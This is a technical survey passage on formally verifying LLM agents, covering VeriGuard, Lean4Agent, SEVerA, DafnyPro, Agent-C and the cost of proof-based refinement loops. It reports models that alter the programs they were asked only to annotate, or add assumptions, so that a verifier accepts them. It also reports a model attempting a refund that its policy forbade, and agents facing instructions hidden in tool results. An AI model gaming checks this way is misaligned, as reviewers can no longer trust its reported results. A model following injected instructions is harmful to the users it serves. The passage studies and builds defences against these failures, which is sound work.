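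Models can also pass nearly all consistency checks and still miss many requirements. In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used 27 systems to test agents that turn requirements into models in Event-B, a formal notation for states and events. They measured consistency as the share of proof obligations (the individual claims that a model must satisfy) that the tools could prove. Their own agent proved 97.86% of these obligations and fulfilled 93.79% of the requirements. An earlier system, PAT-Agent, proved 95.56% but fulfilled only 75.78%. One PAT-Agent model, meant to find the smallest value of a function, passed a model checker (a tool that explores the states a system can reach) but worked only when the smallest value was 3.

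### From a request to a proved policy

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these checks to produce policies that guard an agent while it works. It starts from a description of the agent and a safety request in ordinary language, such as "never refund more than the customer paid".

A language model first writes a Python policy function, which takes the details of an action and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In a separate step, the model writes the constraints that the function must satisfy. A validator then lists ambiguities, contradictions and hidden assumptions in these drafts. The user resolves them, or the model picks the most plausible reading if no user is available.

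Next, the model writes unit tests and revises the function until it passes them. Finally, it turns the constraints into preconditions and postconditions for Nagini, a verifier for Python. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. It may revise the constraints as well as the function. The specification can change to match faulty code, because the model is given the previous version of the function when it revises the constraints.

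Once the policy is in use, it checks each action before the agent carries it out. A language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments, such as the refund amount. The proof covers only the function, so a misread amount can still lead to a wrong decision.

Miculicich and colleagues tested the system on Agent Security Bench, where agents in settings such as finance and commerce face four kinds of attack, including instructions hidden in tool results. They compared it with a guardrail in which a language model gets the same information and judges directly whether an action breaks the policy. Both defences cut the attack success rate to zero with every model. The table gives percentages averaged across the four kinds of attack.

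| Model | Attack success, no defence | Task success, no defence | Task success, guardrail | Task success, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

VeriGuard's advantage over the guardrail is that agents finish more of their legitimate tasks, but this may have little to do with proof. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task success was 38.1% when VeriGuard blocked the whole offending action, 44.6% when it stopped only the suspicious tool call, and 63.3% when it also told the agent which policy it had broken and asked for a new plan. The way the system responds to a violation therefore affects task success about as much as the choice between VeriGuard and the guardrail.

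The researchers also tested VeriGuard by adding its components one at a time. The generated policy alone cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to 9.97%, and the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. Formal verification therefore couldn't lower the rate any further on this benchmark, though it may still help against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

On EICU-AC, a test of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made the right decision every time with all three models tested. On Mind2Web-SC, a test of restrictions on what certain users may do on the web, VeriGuard's accuracy ranged from 95.1% to 97.2%, slightly below the 98.4% of AGrail, a system that uses a language model to check policies. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user must still check by hand that the generated constraints match the intent of the request.

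### Does each step supply what the next one needs?

The same idea applies to a whole workflow, whose steps have to fit together. *Lean4Agent* represents a workflow as a graph in Lean. Each step has an instruction for the language model and lists of the variables the step reads and writes.

The first layer checks the structure, for instance whether some earlier step writes each variable that a later step reads. In the second layer, a language model extracts a precondition and a postcondition for each step from the instruction, and Lean checks that the earlier steps establish every precondition. In a refund workflow, a step that calculates the refund might need the purchase date. If the lookup step saves only the price, the workflow fails the check before anyone runs it.

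Lean can't prove that a language model will carry out an instruction, so the second layer assumes it. In simplified form, for every step *i* and every state Π of the available information,

$$\Pi \models \mathit{pre}_i \implies \exists\, \Pi' = \mathrm{LLM}(i, \Pi).\ \Pi' \models \mathit{post}_i$$

The assumption is that if a step's requirements are met, the model can produce the result the step specifies. A third layer tests this on actual runs, using a mix of Lean, ordinary code and a language-model judge, and is meant to identify the step that failed.

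To test whether the second layer predicts performance, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows and their verification annotations. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly picked three workflows that passed this layer and three that failed, and ran them with five other models. On 50 hard software problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, the passing workflows solved 58.27% and the failing ones 43.47%. On 100 questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench, the figures were 36.60% and 27.53%. The average difference across the two benchmarks is 11.94 percentage points.

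It is unclear whether passing the check caused this gain or whether the workflows that passed were already better. Each group had only three workflows, and those that passed also tended to have better retry loops and more precise variables. Some of the conditions are also effectively design advice, such as judging all the answer choices in a uniform way. On the paper-reading task, 21 of the 40 workflows failed the full check, but only 8 failed once the researchers removed the conditions that apply to the workflow as a whole. Many of the failures therefore came from breaking these broader conditions, and a workflow that meets them might do better even without a proof.

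A smaller experiment is better evidence of a causal effect. The researchers took a failing software workflow whose steps couldn't see earlier parts of the conversation, and gave the steps access to that context. Its success rate rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. In a paper-reading workflow, they passed the reasons for each judgement on to the final step, and GLM-5's score rose from 22% to 43%. The defects that Lean found therefore hurt performance, at least in these two workflows. The gain came from the repairs, so a simpler tool that found the same defects would presumably have been just as useful. GPT-5.5 didn't separate passing software workflows from failing ones when used as a judge. It gave the three passing workflows scores of 2, 0 and 8, and the failing ones 4, 5 and 8.

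LeanEvolve, the companion method, handles workflows that pass the check but fail on a particular problem. It uses the third layer to find the faulty step, has a language model rewrite that part, and tries the same problem again. On the software tasks, this raised the success rate by 7.47 points, from 56.93% to 64.40%, or by 5.07 points without an extra mode in which the model revises the workflow freely. The system saw the unit test results before it tried again, so any second attempt would probably have produced some of the gain. The paper-reading task had a fairer comparison, on 20 questions that had failed the first time. Revisions guided by the formal check fixed about seven percentage points more of these failures than free revisions did.

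### Agreement on a shared mistake

A model that misreads a request can repeat the mistake in the description, the contract and the code, and all of these checks may then pass. If the shop means 30 days from delivery but the model writes 30 days from purchase in all three parts, they will still agree. Clover's perfect record against incorrect programs doesn't cover this case, because Sun and colleagues left out variants that changed all three parts. Even when only the contract and the description shared a weakness, the check that rebuilds the contract from the description caught 30 of 60 variants in ten runs.

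Yu and colleagues found a real example in a telephone company's policy, which says to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a rule that forbids a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule passes every structural check. The researchers found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

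Using several models doesn't remove the problem if they tend to make the same mistakes. Shashank had two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 independently write formal versions of each request, and three Claude models write the code. One request was for a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus on loads of $100 or more. Read literally, the request requires the program to accept a load of $495.01 onto an empty card, although the bonus then takes the balance over the limit. All five versions counted the bonus towards the limit and rejected the load, which removed the conflict between the two rules. The system left the rule about the limit as an open question because its wording had been flagged as ambiguous, but it wrongly certified that all three programs followed the rule about loads.

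Disagreement was a much better signal than agreement. In a related study of hardware designs, all 45 disagreements between two independently written specifications were real errors, while two of the 11 agreements were wrong. Shashank therefore added another model and told it to adopt whichever reading of an ambiguous phrase the others had not chosen. This removed the three false certificates for the gift card, but it also held back 12 of the 87 correct certificates across the ten programming tasks. The method works only if something has already flagged the phrase as ambiguous.

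## Can a proof hold whatever the language model inside the program outputs?

`Refund` was ordinary code, so Dafny could analyze every line of it. Many agent programs also call a language model while they run, for instance to read a customer's message and propose a refund. A verifier can't predict what the model will return, and a proof about one version of the model would no longer apply once somebody fine-tuned it. *Lean4Agent* assumed that the model can produce whatever a step requires. Banerjee and colleagues' system, SEVerA, instead puts a check around each model call, so that the rest of the program receives only outputs that meet a contract.

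Simpler ways to control a model's output have drawbacks. Constrained decoding limits the model, token by token, to text that a grammar allows. It needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't fully expose, and it mostly handles syntax. In its simplest form, it also stops the model from reasoning in free text before it answers. Another option is to filter the finished outputs, but then the program has nothing to return if the filter rejects them all.

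### The guarded call

SEVerA's building block is the "formally guarded generative model", or guarded call for short. Each guarded call has its own local contract. The contract contains no "for all" or "there exists", so a program can evaluate it directly on actual values. Suppose the shop's agent asks a model for a refund *r*, and the local postcondition repeats the shop's two rules:

$$r \le \mathit{paid} \;\land\; (\mathit{days} > 30 \Rightarrow r = 0)$$

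When the agent reaches the guarded call, it goes through these steps:

1. A prompting program builds the prompt from the inputs.
2. The model answers, and another small program extracts the value from the text.
3. A checker evaluates the postcondition. If it holds, the call returns the value.
4. If it doesn't hold, the checker lists the parts that failed, and the prompting program adds them to the next prompt.
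5. After *K* failed samples (five in the experiments), the call runs a fallback, which is ordinary code with no model in it, and returns the result.

For the voucher customer, the model might propose 50 although the customer paid 40. The next prompt would include the failed check, `r <= o.paid`, and the model might then propose 40. If it proposed 50 five times, the program would use the fallback. A suitable fallback would return zero after day 30, and otherwise the smaller of the last proposal and the payment.

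The guarantee depends on the fallback. Before the agent ever runs, Dafny proves that the fallback meets the local contract on every allowed input. A guarded call can then end in only two ways, with a value that passed the check or with the fallback's value, and both meet the contract. Nothing in this argument depends on the model's weights. Writing θ for the weights and *g* for the guarded call,

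$$\forall \theta\ \forall x.\ \Phi_l(x) \implies \Psi_l(x, g_\theta(x))$$

where Φ and Ψ with the subscript *l* are the local precondition and postcondition. This remains true even if the model returns nonsense every time, although the agent would then be no better than its fallback.

### From guarded calls to a proved agent

The user supplies a top-level contract, a library of trusted functions, some training examples and a reward that scores each output. SEVerA looks for the program with the highest average reward among those that provably meet the contract:

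$$\max_f\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} R(x, f(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \forall x.\ \Phi(x) \implies \Psi(x, f(x))$$

Here *R* is the reward and *D* is the set of training examples.

The work has four stages. In the first stage, ideation, a planner model proposes guarded calls, each with a local contract, a prompting program and a fallback. In the search stage, the planner writes an agent in a small subset of Dafny. The agent uses these guarded calls and may not call a model without a guard.

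Dafny next verifies the fallbacks and then the whole agent. It treats each guarded call like any other method call and relies only on that call's local contract. If the proof fails, the planner tries again with Dafny's feedback.

In the last stage, learning, gradient-based training adjusts the weights of the models inside the agent. SEVerA can use standard training methods because no setting of the weights can break the hard constraint. Normally, any update might break such a constraint, which makes training awkward. The training rewards both good final answers and samples that pass the guard, which makes the agent less dependent on its fallbacks. For closed models such as Claude, SEVerA skips this stage and relies on better prompts.

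SEVerA keeps every verified agent in a pool. It runs the best one on the training examples, shows the planner where that agent failed, and starts another round. After ten rounds, it returns the agent with the highest reward.

Only the top-level contract has to come from someone else. The planner can write the local contracts itself, because if one is too weak, the proof of the top-level contract fails.

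The soundness theorem covers any agent *f*\* that SEVerA returns:

$$\varphi_A \implies \forall x.\ \Phi(x) \implies \Psi(x, f^*(x))$$

φ_A stands for all the axioms together. These are statements about the library functions, including their contracts, that the verifier accepts without proof. The theorem doesn't guarantee that SEVerA will find an agent.

Another theorem shows when safety need not reduce performance. If some model-free program meets the top-level contract, and the reward always ranks compliant outputs above non-compliant ones, then there is a compliant agent that scores at least as well as the bare model. The proof constructs this agent by wrapping the bare model in one guarded call, which returns the model's output if it complies and otherwise falls back to the model-free program, whose output scores higher.

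### A formula that must stay above a bound

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the method with symbolic regression, the task of recovering an unknown formula from noisy data. In their example the true formula is

$$f(x) = \sqrt{1.23 \cdot \max(x, 0)}$$

SEVerA receives only noisy measurements and a contract that expresses what a scientist might already know about the formula. The contract requires the result to be at least *x* to the power 0.8 for every *x* from 0 to 1, and at least the square root of *x* for every *x* from 1 upwards.

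The planner defines a guarded call that returns a number between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The call uses a small neural network rather than a language model, but the guard works the same way. If the network's output *y* falls outside the limits, the fallback returns min(max(*l*, *y*), *u*), which is always within them.

One candidate agent computes a straight line, *ax* + *b*, with guarded calls supplying *a* and *b* from the range 0 to 1. Dafny rejects it because the proof must hold for every value the guarded calls could return. Although some lines, such as *x* + 1, satisfy the contract, the calls could also return 0 for both numbers. The result at *x* = 1 would then be 0, but the contract requires at least 1.

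Another candidate returns 0 when *x* is 0 and otherwise computes

$$f(x) = a \cdot x^d, \qquad 1 \le a \le 1.5, \quad 0.5 \le d \le 0.8$$

When *x* is between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power, so *d* ≤ 0.8 makes *x* to the power *d* at least *x* to the power 0.8. When *x* is 1 or more, raising the exponent never lowers the power, so *d* ≥ 0.5 makes *x* to the power *d* at least the square root of *x*. Multiplying by an *a* of at least 1 can't lower the result. When *x* is 0, the bound is also 0. The contract therefore holds for all permitted values of *a* and *d*, and Dafny can prove it from the axioms about powers.

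Training then only has to fit the data. It gives *a* = 1.11 and *d* = 0.503, close to the true values of 1.109 (the square root of 1.23) and 0.5.

SEVerA found a verified formula for 33 of 35 such problems. On the same problems, PySR, an established tool based on genetic programming, produced formulas that broke the contract on test data in 62.9% of cases. For LLM-SR, which uses a language model, the figure was 31.4% or 34.3%, depending on the noise. In the cases where a tool's formula obeyed the contract, SEVerA's formulas fitted the test data better than that tool's.

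### Has the agent changed the program it was asked to prove?

SEVerA's Dafny tasks are proof-only, so the agent may add annotations such as loop invariants and assertions but must not change the code. The agent outputs a program, and the danger is that its code differs from the code the agent received.

A model usually writes out the whole program again, because the additions may belong in several nested loops. It can change the code while doing this. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model added a loop invariant but also changed a counter's starting value from `a+1` to `a`. Similarly, a model asked to prove the first draft of `Refund` could add the cap on the running total. Dafny would accept the changed program, but the shop would still be running the draft without the cap.

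Earlier systems looked for such edits with improvised text comparisons, which missed some. *DafnyPro* uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations and then requires the remaining code to be identical to the original. The check must also treat an added `assume` as a change, or the model could still cheat as Zhao and colleagues observed.

SEVerA makes this check its top-level postcondition. The fallback returns the original program, which satisfies the postcondition by the axiom that a program never differs from itself. One synthesised agent keeps its best attempt so far in a variable that starts as the original program. Every later value comes from a guarded call, so Dafny can prove the loop invariant that the best attempt doesn't alter the original. The agent returns that variable if it runs out of attempts.

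Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered 8.1% of the programs in HumanEvalDafny, a set of short programming problems. The reported percentages fit a test set of 99 programs, which would mean it altered eight. Only three of the eight passed the verifier, and counting those three as successes would raise the model's success rate from 73.7% to 76.8%. On DafnyBench, a larger and harder collection, the model altered 10.3% of the programs, and counting the altered programs that passed would raise its success rate by 2.4 points.

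### Checking tool calls against a policy

For customer service, SEVerA borrows a checker called Agent-C. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed it for rules about the order of tool calls. One of their rules allows an agent to look up an order only if it has already identified the order's owner. In simplified form, with *t* and *t′* for points in the conversation and *o* for an order,

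$$\forall t.\ \mathit{lookup}(t, o) \implies \exists t' < t.\ \mathit{identified}(t', \mathit{owner}(o))$$

Before each tool call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record of past calls and uses Z3 to check whether any continuation of the conversation could satisfy all the rules. It considers continuations because some rules require a later call, such as closing a file after opening it, and an agent that hasn't made that call yet hasn't broken the rule. If Z3 times out or finds no continuation that satisfies the rules, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

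In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy forbidding this in its prompt but still attempted the refund. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the customer to a human. Across 17 adversarial retail conversations, the model completed the harmful action in five without Agent-C and in none with it.

SEVerA's customer-service agents return a list of tool calls, and their top-level postcondition is that the list passes Agent-C's check. The fallback is a single call that transfers the customer to a human. Agent-C already blocks every call that breaks the rules, so SEVerA can improve on it only by completing more of the customers' requests.

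### What the measurements support

The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each system solved and, in brackets, the percentage where it broke the contract. On the Dafny tasks, a solution counts only if it leaves the program unaltered. The Dafny agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In GSM-Symbolic, the system writes formulas that answer school maths problems, and the contract requires only valid syntax.

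| Test | Bare model | Best rival tested | SEVerA without contracts | SEVerA | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 (8.1) | 86.9 (4.0) | 84.8 (5.1) | 97.0 (0) | 5.1 |
| DafnyBench | 68.7 (10.3) | 81.6 (8.2) | 79.2 (7.9) | 89.1 (0) | 7.9 |
| τ²-bench retail | 11.3 (76.3) | 42.2 (0) | 49.4 (10.3) | 53.6 (0) | 15.6 |
| τ²-bench airline | 13.2 (68.4) | 39.4 (0) | 44.7 (25.5) | 52.6 (0) | 21.6 |
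| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3 (10.6) | 44.7 (2.1) | – | 66.0 (0) | 2.1 |

The Dafny tasks use a hand-written repair loop from the DafnyBench project as the baseline, τ²-bench uses Agent-C, and GSM-Symbolic uses a constrained decoder called CRANE.

SEVerA's zero violations follow from its design, because the experiments count violations with the same checkers that the guards enforce. A mistake in a checker would affect both and never show up in the table. The success rates are the real experimental result, since the proof doesn't cover them. Even on the Dafny tasks, the contract requires only that the agent leave the program unaltered. The program doesn't have to verify, and the one the fallback returns usually fails to.

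Some of SEVerA's margins over rivals are less impressive than they look. The airline test has about 38 tasks, so SEVerA solved around 20 and Agent-C around 15, a gap that could be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues also report that their agent with Qwen3-8B beats Agent-C with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, a combination they score at 47.3%. Kamath and colleagues report 43.5% for the same combination, but they used all 50 airline tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark, so neither number gives a like-for-like comparison.

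The table omits *DafnyPro*, a strong competitor on the Dafny tasks that has the same lead author as SEVerA. *DafnyPro* reported 95.3% on HumanEvalDafny and 86.2% on DafnyBench, using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ten attempts per program. The two papers' test sets weren't identical, but including *DafnyPro* cuts SEVerA's lead over the best baseline from ten points to about two. Perhaps SEVerA's achievement is that a planner model wrote an agent that comes with a guarantee and performs about as well as a system experts tuned by hand.

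Banerjee and colleagues argue that contracts also improve performance, because they rule out shortcuts and push the planner towards better agents. SEVerA scored higher with contracts than without them on all four tests where they compared the two. However, adding contracts changed several things at once: the planner received the rules, the guards checked each output, and Dafny rejected agents that it couldn't verify. A planner that was given the rules and used the guards, but skipped the proof, might have done as well.

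Much of the gain comes from telling the model what went wrong after each failure. When the guard only drew a new sample, success on HumanEvalDafny fell from 97.0% to 88.8%, barely above the hand-written loop, and the fallback ran on 9.1% of the programs instead of 5.1%.

The paper also credits the structure of the agents, since the planner wrote separate components for separate kinds of failure. In the published examples, some of those components can never run. The Dafny agent has one for repairing an attempt that altered the program, but every attempt comes from a guarded call, which never returns an altered program. For the same reason, the GSM-Symbolic agent can never run its three components for repairing invalid syntax, and the customer-service agent can never run its component for responding to policy violations. The guards' own retries handle these failures instead. The Dafny agent's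 guard doesn't check whether the proof succeeds, so the component for failed proofs does run and may well help.

On GSM-Symbolic, where Banerjee and colleagues could train the model, training raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers. Training only on the final answer raised accuracy to 61.7%, while training only on passing the guard raised it to 55.3%. There were no contract violations before or after training, which is the best practical demonstration of a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's weights, although the contract is weak.

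Used alone, the fallbacks solved at most 5.4% of the tasks in four of the tests and 29.3% on DafnyBench, where some programs verify without any additions. On the airline tasks, the fallback ran 21.6% of the time, sending those cases to a human because the model couldn't produce an acceptable action.

### What the guarantee rests on

A proof about the agent can be relied on only if its axioms are true, and SEVerA doesn't check them. For customer service, one axiom is that transferring the customer to a human complies with the policy whatever has happened before, and the fallback's proof depends on it. But the returns assistant that Shashank tested was required to ask whether there was anything else before ending the conversation. Under a rule like that, the axiom would be false and the "verified" fallback would break the policy. Contradictory axioms would be worse, since Dafny could then prove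 any agent correct, just as it accepted `PayLateFaulty`.

An axiom can also be true in mathematics and false on a computer. Under the library contract for square roots, the root multiplied by itself exactly equals the original number. But with the floating-point numbers that most programs use, the square of the computed root of 2 is slightly more than 2. This error rarely matters, but an agent that is exactly at a proved bound could fall just below it.

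The library functions must also meet their contracts, always terminate and have no side effects. Calls to a commercial model can time out or return an error, but the proof assumes they always return something. After an agent is verified, the Dafny compiler translates it into Python, and the experiments use the Python version. Banerjee and colleagues assume that this translation is correct for the subset of Dafny they use.

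Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the shop's records while the agent works. If an employee refunded an order between the agent's check and the agent's own refund, the check would be out of date.

People still write the top-level contract, and even a careful one can leave gaps. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues translate the gift-card part into a check that the payment method's identifier contains the text `gift_card`. This doesn't establish that the card exists or belongs to the customer, although the refund tool might check that itself. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the English policy. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, Claude's rules gave the same 42.1% success rate on retail tasks as the hand-written ones, again with full compliance. Claude's rules differed from the hand-written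 ones and tended to include superfluous checks, so the equal scores don't establish that the two sets mean the same thing.

The agents in these experiments are only a few dozen lines long, plus their prompts. For large Dafny programs, *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink et al., 2026) combines a model's help with empirical validation and human supervision.

The contract also does not limit how much time or computation an agent uses. Dafny proves only that each agent eventually stops. The Dafny agent makes up to five attempts, each with up to five samples, so one program can take 25 model calls, though the average was much lower in practice. SEVerA needed 18.2 seconds per program on HumanEvalDafny and 25.6 on DafnyBench, 1.9 and 2.5 times as long as the bare model, and it used between three and four times as many tokens. On τ²-bench it took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the bare model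 and was faster than Agent-C.

These are times per task for a finished agent. They exclude the search that produced the agent, in which every rejected draft requires another call to the planner and another proof attempt. Each run of Dafny has a four-minute limit.

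## Why does formal verification slow a repeated refinement loop?

An agent that improves a program by trial and error may rewrite it dozens of times, and if every version needs a proof, each rewrite takes longer. SEVerA's finished agents took 1.9 to 2.5 times as long per Dafny task as the bare model, but each of those tasks involved a single program that didn't change.

Formal verification can slow a repeated refinement loop in several ways. A proof attempt can take much longer than a quick test run, and it may hit a time limit. The agent also has to get loop invariants and a proof right for each version, as well as the code. An edit can break old proofs, sometimes of code the agent didn't touch. Each failure adds an error report to the language model's context, which makes later calls slower and sometimes worse. All of these problems show up as a longer wait, so it helps to start with a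 calculation that separates them.

### The 4/δ formula

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as a chain of four stages: the language model writes code, the code compiles, the model finds the loop invariants, and the SMT solver completes the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the agent retries the stage until it succeeds, then moves to the next.

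Let *E* be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The agent always makes at least one. With probability 1 − δ that attempt fails, which puts the agent back where it started, with *E* attempts still to come:

$$E = 1 + (1-\delta)E \implies E = \frac{1}{\delta}$$

Four stages therefore take 4/δ rounds on average, or eight rounds if δ is 0.5. The stages don't need to share a success rate. If stage *i* succeeds with probability δᵢ, the expected number of rounds is

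$$\mathbb{E}[n] = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{1}{\delta_i}$$

Suppose the success rates per round are 0.9 for writing code, 0.9 for compiling, 0.4 for invariants and 0.5 for the proof. A verified revision then takes an average of 1.1 + 1.1 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.7 rounds. An agent that only needs code that compiles stops after the first two stages, which take 2.2 rounds. Over 50 revisions, that is about 336 rounds against 111. The invariant and proof stages account for the difference. Doubling the success rate for invariants would save 1.25 rounds per revision, while perfect compilation would save only 0.11.

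Rounds also differ in length. If *m* is the time the language model takes to respond and *v* the time the check takes, the expected total time is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{m_i + v_i}{\delta_i}$$

Slow checks raise *v*, extra artifacts add terms to the sum, and a longer context raises *m* and may lower δ. The formula doesn't cover broken proofs, because they send the agent back to a stage it has already passed.

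### 90,000 trials without a language model

Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 simulated trials, run without a language model or verifier, confirmed their formula. Each trial added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the formula assumes, and the whole experiment took about a tenth of a second of computing time. At δ = 0.5, for example, the average was 8.012 rounds, against a predicted 8. The close match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real loops. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real language models to future work.

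The paper also contains a second formula, 4/δ − 3, which gives 5 rounds instead of 8 at δ = 0.5 and so contradicts the simulations. Both formulas can be right if they count rounds differently. The first counts each attempt at a stage as a separate round. But in many real loops, the language model writes code and invariants in one response, which can pass several stages at once, so only failures add rounds. The expected number of failures is 4/δ − 4, and the final, successful response brings the total to 4/δ − 3 rounds. Counted this way, the example above needs 3.7 rounds with proof and 1.2 without, still about three to one.

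A mistake in the paper matters more to anyone setting a time limit. The paper bounds the chance of needing more than *k* rounds by a fixed constant times (1 − δ) to the power *k*. But the agent needs four successes to finish, so it is still unfinished after *k* rounds if it has had three or fewer. The number of ways to place three successes among *k* rounds grows with *k*, so no fixed constant is large enough. At δ = 0.5, the paper's bound on the chance of needing more than 17 rounds is about 1 in 16,000, while the true chance under the paper's assumptions is about 1 in 157.

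The larger problem is the formula's assumption that every retry is independent and has the same chance of success. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 14.5% of a sample of VeriContest proofs in the first round, which at a constant rate would have grown to 79% after ten rounds. It reached 48.5% with error messages, and far less without them. Some problems are easy for a given language model and others are nearly out of reach, so the problems left after a few rounds are mostly hard ones.

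The formula fits Claude Opus 5.5 much better. On the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs, the model succeeded on 36% at the first attempt. A constant success rate of 36% per round predicts 49 proofs within ten rounds, which matches the actual result. One matching total is weak evidence, but assuming a constant rate may cause less error when there are few problems the model cannot solve.

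Average success rates are also misleading when some revisions are harder than others. If half of an agent's revisions have a 0.7 chance of getting the invariants right and the other half have a 0.1 chance, the average is 0.4, as in the example above. But the expected number of attempts at that stage is 5.7, rather than the 2.5 expected if every revision had a 0.4 chance. Dantas and colleagues take their typical values of δ, from 0.36 to 0.88, from published success rates on different tasks with different models. One of those rates is GPT-4's 54.3% on repairing security flaws in a single attempt. It doesn't show whether the other 45.7% would succeed on a retry. If some would fail every time, the expected number of rounds is infinite.

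### Slow checks and timeouts

Even a small loop can produce a very long formula. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rust function of about 15 lines that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers. To check that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant, Verus sends the solver a query of about 6,000 lines, most of them standard facts about lists and other types. In one project written in F\*, another verification language, the median query was 14 megabytes, and solvers needed several seconds just to read and prepare it.

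Z3 solved 99.8% of 4,086 Verus queries and 98.0% of 11,674 Dafny queries within a minute. But Shah and colleagues point out that every query came from a project that its developers had already verified with Z3, and that the developers would have rewritten any code Z3 couldn't handle. These rates are therefore a poor guide to a refinement loop, where an agent sends the verifier mostly unfinished work.

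Extra assurance that the solver is right also takes time. When Shah and colleagues had Z3 record a proof that another program could check, it solved only 66.5% of the Dafny queries within a minute. Verifiers normally run the solver without recording a proof, so an agent avoids this delay if its users are willing to trust the solver.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured solving time when the answer isn't known in advance. A language model suggests one loop invariant for a C program, and the verifier UAutomizer then checks whether the invariant is true and whether it helps prove the target property. Models in the GPT-5 series answered in roughly 0.6 to 1.4 seconds. With invariants from GPT-5.2, solving took 22.2 seconds on average under a 60-second limit and 105.1 seconds under a 500-second limit.

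The longer limit raised the number of solved tasks only from 681 to 710 out of 866. The averages seem to count each unsolved task at the full time limit. If so, the 156 tasks that remained unsolved account for about 90 seconds of the 105-second average, which means the solver spent most of its time on failed attempts.

Some checks can also be slow even when the average check is fast. In *VeriLocc* (2025), a small language model assigns a program's values to the registers of a graphics chip, and Z3 checks the result. The language model took 945 milliseconds on average and Z3 took 32, but the slowest check took 7.7 seconds.

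A time limit on each check limits the delay, but it can reject a correct program whose proof needs longer. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) allowed 20 seconds for each Dafny check and 500 seconds for the whole attempt, so 25 timeouts would use all the available time even if the language model responded instantly. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models against live verifiers with limits of 30 and 90 seconds, and counted a timeout as a failure. They found verification was not the bottleneck in a training step. But training can run many attempts in parallel, whereas an agent revising one program often has to wait for a result before it can write the next version.

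### More artifacts to get right

One wrong line of proof can make the verifier reject the whole program. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of needing several repairs at once by removing parts of the proofs from verified Rust code in which several threads share data. Agents had 20 minutes to restore the missing parts without changing the code or its contracts.

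Four coding agents running GPT-5.6 Luna filled between 75% and 85% of the 75 gaps when each gap was a separate task. When the researchers removed all the selected proofs from a module at once, the same agents repaired only 5 to 8 of 17 modules, or 29–47%. The modules have a little over four gaps each on average. If an agent fills each gap with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it fills four with probability

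$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

which is in the middle of the observed range. The drop therefore doesn't have to mean that the repairs interfere with one another, although the agents also had no more time for a whole module than for one gap. A follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6 does suggest some further difficulty. It solved five of the seven single gaps that had defeated all the earlier agents, but only one of the seven modules that were still unsolved.

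How much the extra artifacts slow the loop depends on what the agent keeps after a failure. In the four-stage example, an agent that keeps every part that has passed needs an average of 3.7 responses per revision. An agent that starts over after each failure must get everything right in one response, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.162. It needs an average of 6.2 responses, compared with 1.2 for code that only has to compile.

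### Proofs that break after small edits

A proof can fail after an edit even though the program still works. Suppose the shop's agent moves the cap in `Refund` out of the loop, so that the program adds up all the prices and then caps the total at the amount paid. Every customer gets the same refund as before, and every test passes. But the running total can now exceed the payment inside the loop, so the invariant `r <= o.paid` is false and Dafny rejects the method. The agent has to notice that the new version no longer needs that invariant and delete it.

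A proof can also fail after an edit that doesn't affect its logic, such as renaming a variable. Researchers call this instability or brittleness. After several verification teams complained about it, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues built a benchmark of 17,043 queries to measure it, described in *Mariposa* (2023). The study covered six projects and used about 578 days of processor time.

One source of brittleness is the way solvers handle "for all". Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, use an example with three facts:

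$$\forall x.\ f(x+1) > f(x), \qquad f(0) > 0, \qquad f(3) < 0$$

The solver can apply the first fact to 0, 1 and 2, which gives *f*(3) > *f*(2) > *f*(1) > *f*(0) > 0 and contradicts the third fact. A "for all" statement has infinitely many instances, so the solver needs a rule for when to stop. A common rule limits the depth of such chains. Suppose the limit is 3 and each use of the first fact adds 1 to the depth.

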